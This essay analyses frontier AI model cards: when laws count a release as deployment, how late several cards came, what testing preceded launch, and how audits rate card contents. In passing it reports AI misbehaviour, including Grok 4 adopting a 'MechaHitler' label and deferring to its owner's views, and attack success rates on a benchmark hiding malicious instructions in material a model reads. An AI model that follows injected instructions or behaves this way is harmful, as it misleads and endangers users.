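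Read literally, a clause without a later date takes effect when the act does, so reports would be due from 2027. But large developers have to summarize in these reports the risk assessments carried out under their frameworks, and Illinois doesn't require a framework until a year later, so the legislature may have meant the two duties to begin together. Large developers will already be publishing these reports for California and New York, so the start date matters mainly for whether Illinois could act against one that didn't publish.

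### The European Union

The EU AI Act uses the term "placing on the market", rather than "deploy", for the event that brings a general-purpose model under its rules. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free experimental model from a company like Google fits that definition fairly easily.

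The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development only before a company places the model on the market, so a developer can't use the exclusion for a model it has already supplied to European users. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give examples of placing a model on the market, including offering it through a programming interface, as a download, or inside a chatbot on a website or in an app. None of these examples requires the model to be a stable version.

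The guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from the same large training run as one model. So if Google offers an experimental version in March and a stable one in June, it places the model on the market in March. The guidelines give no special status to general availability, the stage at which Google had planned to publish a card.

Most of what the developer must provide at that point is not public. The Act requires technical documentation for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, and a public summary of the training data. Developers must also assess and reduce the risk from models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice, which details these duties, send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they place such a model on the market, or up to 15 business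 days later if they provide an interim version first. The code calls for a public summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company could comply fully with European rules without giving users a model card.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, that were already on the market when the duties began.

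### Four releases under each definition

The table below applies each text to four releases as if it had been in force and binding on the developer. It covers only the kind of release, not the thresholds for computing power and capability. An asterisk marks an answer that the wording leaves open. A court or regulator would settle such questions under the laws, while the parties would be left to argue over them under the voluntary commitments.

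| Text | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Claude Mythos Preview | Experimental Llama 4 on LMArena | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: significant public release | Yes | No, not public | Unclear* | Public, but perhaps not significant* |
| G7: significant release | Yes | Probably* | Unclear* | Perhaps not significant* |
| Seoul: deployment, undefined | Probably* | Probably* | Unclear* | Probably* |
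| California, New York and Illinois: available to a third party, unless mainly to develop or evaluate | Probably* | Yes | Probably not* | Yes, if the changes were substantial* |
| EU: first supply on the EU market | Yes | Yes, if any partner was in the EU* | Unclear* | No, a version of a model already on the market* |

**Claude Mythos Preview** is the only one of the four that came out after SB 53 took effect. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so they could find and fix security flaws in their software. A sponsor of the Illinois law cited the model as an example of the dangers he had in mind, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) notes that Anthropic had called it too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

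Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, although very few people could use the model and the White House commitments didn't require a card. The partners were using the model to secure their own systems, not to evaluate it. So if Anthropic used more than 10^26 operations to train it, a figure the company hasn't published, California law required a report by the day the first partner got access, though the report could have been much shorter.

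**The experimental Llama 4** is the best candidate for an exemption. Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised a high LMArena score for one of them, Maverick. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not publish. LMArena visitors enter a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The state laws would probably exempt this use because it is plainly evaluation.

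Meta also got publicity from the score. A company could put a specially tuned model on a comparison site, advertise the result, and owe no report because the site exists to evaluate models. The card for the published Maverick would describe a version that behaved differently from the one people had voted for. Mitchell and colleagues warned in 2018 that a card for one version can mislead users of another. A court that looked at Meta's main reason for entering the model might decide it was marketing, but it would need evidence of Meta's intent.

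**DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp** shows how little an experimental label can mean once a model's weights are public. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in September 2025 to test a more efficient way of processing long texts, and called it an intermediate step toward its next design. The license lets anyone use, change and sell the model. California's definition of deployment includes "modification" and "copying". A developer that gives up all control over what people do with a model also can't easily claim that those people are mainly evaluating it.

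It is less clear whether the release was big enough to qualify. The model performed about as well as its predecessor, so it may not have been "significant" under the White House commitments or the G7 code. The new design might still count as a substantial modification under the state laws. DeepSeek was not among the original signatories in Seoul and made no promise to the White House.

Two of the four releases would have been exempt from the state laws regardless of their labels, because they used too little training compute. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of training tokens. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, the base of V3.2-Exp, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3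 × 10^24 operations, and later training added only a little. Both totals are less than a twentieth of the state laws' 10^26 threshold and are also below Europe's 10^25. Google hasn't published a figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A foreign developer that passed the threshold would probably still be covered. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. This reach is explicit in New York's law but has to be inferred from California's. The article also reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

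The threshold may change before then. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks that would require further legislation. They gave the state's Department of Technology until January 1, 2027, to make its first recommendations on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

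## Whether a late model card means late safety testing

Many critics of late model cards worry more about the tests behind the document than about the missing document itself. One participant in Zach Stein-Perlman's online exchange said that the month-long wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's results mattered mainly because it suggested that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before releasing it. Google and OpenAI have both said that they tested first and published later, and an adviser to xAI defended Grok 4 similarly.

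Both sides can be partly right. OpenAI says it tested its Deep Research tool before launch and did more testing before the card came out. For the other late cards, the public record doesn't show how much testing the developer had finished by launch.

The significance of a delay also depends on when the developer usually publishes its model cards. Google said it was holding the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro until the production launch, so the card would have been late even if all the tests were complete. A delay is more worrying when the company normally publishes on launch day and gives no reason for the delay.

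### Launch dates and card dates

The table starts each count on the day when people outside the developer's own circle of testers could first use the model.

| Release | First access | Date of card | Gap | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days | Card would follow when more subscribers got access |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | None | |
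| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days (34 for dangerous capabilities) | Release was experimental |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | None | |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days | None given |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None | |
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | None | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | None | |
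| Grok 4.20 | By February 17, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | At least 49 days | None given |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | 6 days | None given |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | None | |

Some of these dates differ in press reports. TIME counted 22 days for Deep Research, but OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) is dated February 2 and the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated February 25, 23 days later. Grok 4 came out late on July 9, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). TIME reported on August 29, 2025, that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was "last updated" on August 20. Either the reporter missed the card or xAI put it online after the date printed on it.

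Something similar happened a year later with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, criticized the company for releasing the model without a card. The model lacked one for six days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on July 8, and the first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14. Forkast, which published Park's article, then reported in *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) that Grok 4.6 was the second release in a row without a card. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, the day of the launch according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The date on a card is the developer's own claim, so an archived copy of the company's website would be better proof of when the card went up.

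The longest gap, for Grok 4.20, is also the one known least precisely. People were using the model by February 17, 2026, at the latest. A post on X that day, reproduced by the technology site KOCPC, recommended it for reading blood tests and MRI scans, though the site's editor advised seeing a doctor. xAI published the card seven weeks later, and in it warned against relying on the model for medical decisions without human oversight and expert validation. Google made Grok 4.20 generally available to its cloud customers a week after that, on April 14, according to Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*. xAI may have been following the rule Google once defended, that a card should be published with the production launch, but it has not said so.

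The cards that came out on time show that these companies could publish promptly. OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and published its system card the same day, two days after the card for Deep Research. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also came out on launch day, between two cards with some of the longest delays in the table.

### What was tested before launch

Deep Research is an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's launch post reported many capability scores but no safety results. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published a model card for o3-mini, a smaller model. The commentary *We're in Deep Research* complained that there was "not even a public explanation of why there's no public explanation".

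OpenAI added an explanation, dated February 3, to the launch post. It said it had safety-tested the early version of o3 that powered the tool and rated it "medium" risk, the highest rating at which its rules allowed deployment. It said it had also tested the added risks of letting the model browse the web, and would publish the card when it extended access from Pro subscribers to those on the cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI also gave Transformer some information about the tests on request. This is fairly good evidence that the main tests came first, since OpenAI announced a specific rating three weeks before it published the card to support it.

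OpenAI wrote in the card that its first tests had revealed ways to improve its methods, and that it took time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". It did not say which results came from this later testing.

For some findings, the date matters a lot. One outside tester used Deep Research to find the social media channels of a group known for promoting violence. OpenAI responded to risks of this kind by training the model further to refuse harmful requests. That training could have protected users from the first day if the tester found the problem in January, but not if it was found in mid-February, two weeks after Pro subscribers got the tool.

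The evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro is more mixed. Google said it ran its own tests before the release, but it gave the UK AI Security Institute the model only afterwards. Some critics inferred from this that no outside tester had seen the model before the public did. They may be right, but the institute's late access doesn't prove it, because Google didn't say when its other outside testers tested the model.

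xAI disclosed the least. When Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed or was coming, the company did not answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but without a card nobody outside xAI could answer him.

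Grok 4's behavior after launch gave outsiders some evidence about xAI's testing. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a meme in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. xAI fixed both faults by changing the model's instructions. A few hours of ordinary questions might have exposed them before launch, so xAI's testing of everyday behavior was probably limited. This is little evidence about its weapons tests, which cover different problems.

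For Grok 4.20, xAI gave unnamed outside evaluators an "early snapshot" to test the model's refusals and its tendency to deceive. This testing may not have come before launch, because the card covers the version deployed by April. If xAI had updated the model since February, the early snapshot could have been a version the public was already using.

SpaceXAI was apparently still gathering results for the first Grok 4.5 card after the model launched. In the card, SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of AI research tasks. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on July 9, the day after Grok 4.5 launched. Unless SpaceXAI had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran the comparison when Grok 4.5 was already on sale. This evidence concerns only the competitor's score, so SpaceXAI may still have run Grok's own safety tests before launch.

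### Why cards come late

Deliberate policy is the explanation for late model cards with the best evidence. Google and OpenAI each said openly that the card would come at a later stage of the release, although they could have chosen to publish it on the first day.

There is also good evidence that developers gave safety results a lower priority than capability results. Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 all launched with benchmark scores or claims of record performance. OpenAI reported Deep Research's score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam on launch day, but did not publish its safety scores until more than three weeks later. Part of the difference may be practical, because a computer can grade a benchmark in hours while people have to read and judge the results of adversarial testing, but a company can hold a launch until both are ready. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford,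 asked TIME how much of Google's investment in AI was going into public safety and how much into computing power. SpaceXAI wrote that the "primary purpose" of the Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities.

Unfinished testing clearly contributed to the Deep Research delay, and it is reasonable to suspect the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published that model's general safety scores first and its dangerous-capability results 12 days later. The second set may not have been ready, or Google may still have been deciding how much to publish.

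Google may have been waiting for outside testers too, since it relied on them to grade the model's answers on chemical weapons. This is a guess, because nobody at Google has said that the testers' work delayed the card.

The Grok releases don't fit well with the popular explanation that model cards are late because launch schedules are crowded. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.6 only 35 days after Grok 4.5, yet Grok 4.6 had a same-day card and Grok 4.5 did not. Grok 4.6 was an extension of Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI could reuse much of the earlier card.

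Haste may have affected the card's accuracy more than its timing. On July 20, six days after the first Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI issued a revised version. The first card gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 0% on a hacking test, with a note that the model had refused the tasks. The revision changed this to 78.1%, a figure from Anthropic's own documents. The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. On a web research test, it lowered the reported accuracy of Grok 4.5 from 85.3% to 38.4% and that of Opus 4.8 from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new numbers are identical to the two models' scores on a database test one page earlier, so someone probably pasted in the wrong chart.

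SpaceXAI corrected the Grok 4.6 card after five days, including results on whether the model would help with hacking, how it responded to talk of self-harm, and how honest it was under pressure. Stein-Perlman had worried that launch-day deadlines would lead to rushed tests, and these corrections give his worry some support. But SpaceXAI listed them in a changelog, and readers were probably better off with a card that needed correcting than with none.

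A staff shortage could plausibly explain a late card, but there is almost no evidence for it. OpenAI published cards for o3-mini, Deep Research and GPT-4.5 within about four weeks, and the same people may have worked on all three. If so, OpenAI prioritized GPT-4.5 over a product already in use. The company has not given workload as a reason.

There is even less evidence that legal review delayed the card. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reported that the model would reach the European Union in mid-July, about when the card appeared. But European rules don't generally require a public card, so the timing may be a coincidence. Lawyers had more reason to worry about California's SB 53, but its deadline would normally be a reason to publish sooner.

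### How outsiders could learn when a developer ran its tests

Developers usually describe the timing of their tests in general terms. SpaceXAI's announcement of Grok 4.6 advertised its "widest-ever suite of pre-deployment testing" and, in the same sentence, mentioned testing after deployment, so readers can't tell which results existed on launch day. A model card could make this clear by giving the date of each test and the exact version of the model tested. This should take little work, since a competent testing team already records both. Anthropic already does something similar in its Risk Reports.

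A developer that has finished its tests but not its model card could also prove this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its raw results on launch day. An auditor could later confirm that the results existed by then, but would still have to judge the quality of the tests.

If a model card names the outside testers, reporters and researchers can ask them when they received the model, although a confidentiality agreement may stop them from answering. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 did not name the model's evaluators.

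#### Government testing

A government institute's account of safety testing is useful because the institute doesn't depend on the developer for business. Yet the public waited five months to learn when the British institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. If either the institute or the company routinely published the date of access, people wouldn't have to ask for it.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By the beginning of August, the White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing these models but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even disclose that a company took part.

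The public therefore depends on what companies choose to mention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". His remark is evidence that the government had access, but it doesn't reveal what officials tested or whether the model passed. The Center for Democracy and Technology has urged the White House to release the framework, and Tim Harper of the center complained of a broader lack of transparency.

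Confidential testing can still make a model safer if officials find a problem and the company fixes it. Government involvement is sometimes visible in the launch schedule. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, then released it more widely in July. Outsiders could see the staged launch, but not what the government had learned between the two releases.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

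Evaluators who work inside a company could determine more directly whether testing was late, because they can see which tests are complete when a model launches. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

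In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the AI research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. An assessor may not be able to investigate whether OpenAI finished its tests before a launch unless its agreement covers that. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A warning that OpenAI had released a model with its tests unfinished would be most useful in the first few days after the release, and even a month's delay could make it as late as the model cards that critics complained about.

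## What a model card should contain and what published cards contain

A developer can publish a model card on launch day and still leave out what readers need. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had only five safety scores, each reported as a change from an older model's score. Some cards from 2026 are as long as a novella but can still leave readers unable to tell whether the model is safer than a competitor's.

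### Ten things a frontier card needs

The nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 had no place for dangerous capabilities, safeguards or the decision to release a model. A card for a frontier model needs at least the following:

1. The model's identity, version and dates. Developers change models after launch, and users need to know whether the card still describes the one they have.
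2. Its intended uses, and the uses the developer advises against or forbids.
3. Its training data. This matters to anyone worried about copyright or privacy, and to researchers who suspect that the model saw the test questions in training.
4. Capability results, with the conditions of each test.
5. Dangerous-capability evaluations, with the threshold for each and how close the model came.
6. Behavior tests, such as how often the model invents facts, misreports its work, exceeds its instructions or refuses harmless requests.
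7. Safeguards, and whether they were on or off during each test.
8. Outside testing, including who did it, when, and on which version.
9. Known limits of the model and of the tests.
10. The reasoning that led from these results to the decision to release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does well on the first item and badly on the third. The card came out on September 3, 2026, and its change log has six entries for that month. One corrects the model's scores on a health test, which OpenAI had run with the wrong settings. OpenAI describes the training data in one sentence, saying that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. A hospital can't tell from this whether the model was trained on medical records.

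Capability thresholds help readers only if they are clearly defined. Google's current framework has "tracked" capability levels as well as critical ones. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the two levels for weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that Google doesn't explain the difference. When a card reports that a model reached neither level, readers don't know how much harm that rules out.

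Readers need to know about safeguards partly because the same test measures different things with and without them. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026), Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, which Google ran without safeguards. The score is a fair guide to what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, but not to what an ordinary user would get.

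Developers most often leave the last item incomplete. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and proposes a good test. An outside reader should be able to trace a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the risk that remains. If a step is missing, the reader has only a summary of the company's judgment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new "safety cases" and a safety review that a model must pass before each stage, from research to public release. A shortened safety case in each card would supply most of what Samadi wants.

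### What the law and a reporting standard require

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic information that would fit on one page: its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part and what other steps they took under their safety frameworks.

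The safety report that companies send to the Commission's AI Office under the EU code of practice must contain much more. For each relevant evaluation, a company has to describe the tasks, the scoring and how it drew out the model's best performance. It should compare scores with human baselines where it can, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also justify the release and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for companies that follow the code, has separate sections on what these reports contain and how companies update them.

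| Item | SB 53 (public) | EU code (sent to the AI Office) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Release date, website, contact | Every version and how they differ |
| Intended use | Yes, with restrictions | Past and expected use |
| Training data | No | General description |
| Capability results and test conditions | No | For tests of systemic risk |
| Dangerous capabilities | Summary, from large developers | Detailed results |
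| Behavior | Only as part of catastrophic risk | Where it affects systemic risk |
| Safeguards | Steps under the framework, from large developers | Yes, with their limits |
| Outside testing | Extent, from large developers | Evaluators' reports, or the reason for having none |
| Known limits | No | Uncertainty in the risk assessment |
| Reasoning behind release | Not directly | Yes |

A reader of the public Californian report could therefore learn that a large developer assessed a model's biological risk and found it acceptable, but not what the testers asked the model to do. The European report would include those tasks, but the public doesn't normally see that report.

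McCaslin and colleagues tried to fill this gap for chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard proposed in 2025 after they consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer that follows STREAM explains which threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how testers elicited the model's best performance, how the model and a human or other baseline performed, and what the company concluded. The standard includes a three-page template, so a team that has already run the tests has only modest extra work. STREAM doesn't cover the other items in the list, and a company can follow it and still choose weak tests.

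### Why a score needs its test conditions

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The four-attempt figure is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker, who can keep trying, while the first-attempt figure is more relevant to someone who gets one answer and can't check it.

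Success rates for different numbers of attempts also help readers understand how a model fails, which they couldn't work out from a single score. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same chance of success on every task, and each attempt were independent, it would have failed all four attempts on only 0.441⁴, or about 4%, of the tasks and solved the other 96%. It actually solved far fewer, which means that it mostly failed the same tasks repeatedly and that an attacker would gain little by retrying.

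Scores also depend on the prompt and settings. Engadget reported that Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, while Free Systems lists the score as 99.9. Engadget also relayed a warning that companies had set up their systems differently for this test, for example by giving some of them persistent memory. Google listed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 71.6% on a long-context test in one model card and at 81.5% in the next, a month later, and explained the difference in neither. In a more extreme case, SpaceXAI corrected a rival's hacking score from 0% to 78.1%, since the original zero came from refusals.

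A model card should also report how well humans do on the same tasks. A score of 88.0% on SRE-Bench would be alarming if skilled engineers could solve only a third of the tasks in a week, and much less so if they could solve all of them in a morning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes a result that readers couldn't judge without a human baseline. Google gave the model a program for fine-tuning a language model, and the model cut its running time from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution took 94 seconds, so the model's version ran twice as fast.

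Even this result is incomplete, because the card doesn't include the alert threshold. Google wrote that the model's average score across all the AI research tasks was still below it. That average was 1.27, on a scale where the human reference scores 1, so the threshold must be above 1.27, but readers can't tell how far above.

Some cards do contain these details. In its comparison of dangerous-capability tests, the Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with reporting how it drew out its model's performance on biological tests and how human experts did on them.

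### What the audits found

Four audits or comparisons since December 2025 have looked at large numbers of cards. They disagree, sometimes dramatically, because they count different things.

Mamirov and colleagues automated their review of model documentation. A search tool collected public documents for each of 50 models. Three language models then separately labeled each item on a list as detailed, merely mentioned, or absent, and the majority label was used. The review cost less than $3 in total. Safety evaluations counted for 25% of a model's score, and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks for another 20%. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most other companies scored less than 60%.

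The 50 models lost the most points on deception. They lost 148 of a possible 200 points (4 per model), or 74%, compared with 62% for hallucinations and 58% for child safety.

The paper describes 23 items, but its table lists 36. More seriously, no item covers the reasoning behind a release or the involvement of outside evaluators, and red-teaming results count only a quarter as much toward the score as a description of the model's architecture. A company can also score well by describing a poor test in detail.

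The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, published the same month, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the two averages aren't quite comparable because the Index changed its indicators and added companies, including xAI. IBM scored 95. xAI tied for last with 14, even though it was among the most transparent companies in the other study. The results differ mainly because many of the Index's indicators cover training data, computing power and how people use a model after release, the subjects companies disclose least about.

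*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for safety terms from a US government list. All but two of the models had a card, and 425 had an explicit license, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Information security was the most common safety topic, in 288 cards, followed by weapons in 256 and harmful bias in 183.

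Many of the mentions that the researchers found by keyword search gave little detail. Developers often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or any way the model had failed. Cards also rarely disclosed whether a developer had trained its model on another model's output. A model trained this way can inherit the other model's refusal habits and weaknesses.

The researchers also found that a model's popularity had almost no connection with how thoroughly its developer documented its risks. The developer's habits mattered much more. This finding weakens the hope that customers will push companies to write better cards, although large customers may be getting answers privately.

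For open models, even a clear statement of intended use may have no legal force. Most of the 500 models had permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use. If a developer grants those rights and then lists forbidden uses on its website, the list is probably only advice.

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, tried to fit the most useful facts about each frontier model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They collected 22 model and system cards and related pages, about 476,000 words in total, which would take more than 30 hours to read. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Companies often tested different things, and two that used the same benchmark might have used different versions, tools or subsets of the tasks. Many models also scored so close to the maximum that small differences meant little.

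This newsletter project had no scoring system, so it is weaker evidence of how much companies disclose than the audits are. But it describes Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation, which fits the Index's score of 14 better than the 80% that Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI for earlier models.

### How the newest cards compare

Mamirov and colleagues also read one card from each of five leading developers and noted what it emphasized. Their notes describe late 2025, but they put all five companies side by side:

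| Developer | Model | What the card emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Outside red teaming, biological and cyber tests, deception |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 | Alignment, interpretability, reward hacking, model welfare |
| Google | Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, framework results |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, fine-tuning, safeguards |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attack, dual-use risks |

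(Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings.)

Meta's card was, by some accounts, the weakest on safety. Fortune compared it in length and detail with Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and noted that safety experts had criticized both cards. Meta has since moved on to its Muse models.

Some of these differences have narrowed. In June 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card for that model lacked the work on alignment and model welfare that he expected from Anthropic. By September, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra had a long section on alignment. In one set of tests, the model worked in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and many chances to do harm. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of cases,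 compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the policy, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% but Astra's only to 3.0%, and Astra leaked data slightly more often than without it. A customer could use these figures to decide how much to rely on confirmation prompts.

SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 covers hacking, self-harm and honesty under pressure. A year earlier, xAI sorted its tests for Grok 4 into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies, and dual-use capabilities. That scheme is sensible but much narrower than Anthropic's.

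The companies use similar words for different thresholds of dangerous capability. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Mowshowitz, Google reported that it couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching its first "critical capability level" for cyberattacks. Google's level measures how much a model helps attackers, while OpenAI's measures what a model can do largely on its own, so the two results don't show which model is more dangerous.

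Numbers from the same test can also mislead. Help Net Security reports that attacks on Google's Argon succeeded 0.7% of the time on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan that hides malicious instructions in material a model reads. OpenAI reported 8.5% for Astra on Gray Swan's attacks, about twelve times as high, but that figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance per attempt would be only about 0.6%. OpenAI's chart also shows the chance for a single attempt, and a fair comparison would depend on whether Google's number measures success in one attempt or across several.

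OpenAI is now fairly open about outside testing. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's November card includes results from Sequitur Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, even where they conflict with OpenAI's own. xAI did not name the outside evaluators of Grok 4.20.

Published model cards remain weakest on training data. OpenAI's single sentence about it is typical, and the Transparency Index found that it is one of the subjects on which companies are most secretive.

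A card's page count doesn't reflect any of these differences. Most of Google's evidence on Argon is in the separate safety report, not the 14-page card, and Anthropic put some of the reasoning for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card in the August Risk Report. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has grown since launch, partly because the company added appendices about other models and a new product. A table with thresholds, attempts and baselines could be more useful than fifty pages without them.

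### Following a Gemini Flash card back to its safety results

Google shortens many of its cards by referring to earlier ones. The table shows where a reader who starts from the Gemini 3.8 Flash card has to look for two of the ten items.

| Card | Dangerous-capability results | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | See 3.7 Flash | See 3.7 Flash |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | In the card, with a separate report | See 3.6 Flash |
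| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | See 3.1 Pro | See 3.5 Flash |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | See 3.1 Pro | See 3 Flash |
| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | In the card; details in the 3 Pro report | See 3 Pro |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | See the 3 Pro report | See 3 Pro |
| 3 Pro, November 2025 | In the card, with a separate report | In the card |

To find out what data Google used to train Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reader has to open six model cards, ending with the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind wrote that it had put more about training data into that card than into previous ones. But the card is ten months older than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and some of the later models have a knowledge cutoff of March 2026. The cards don't show what data Google added after Gemini 3 Pro.

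The dangerous-capability results for 3.8 Flash are in the previous model's card. In the 3.8 card, Google DeepMind mentioned only that 3.7 Flash had reached none of the framework's levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) also reports that the model had passed the alert thresholds for both cyberattacks and weapons. Some of the experts who tried to get help with a weapon obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios that Google tested. Google judged that the model was below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it. That judgment is defensible, but a hospital or a bank that read only the newest card wouldn't know that Google had needed to make it.

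Google DeepMind's July card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, apart from some extra testing on cyberattacks. The 3.1 Pro card has a table of results but refers readers to the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro for more on the evaluations. So someone who wants to know how Google tested for a danger in the July model ends up reading about a model from eight months earlier. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* called the 3.1 Pro card thin because it had little more than a summary.

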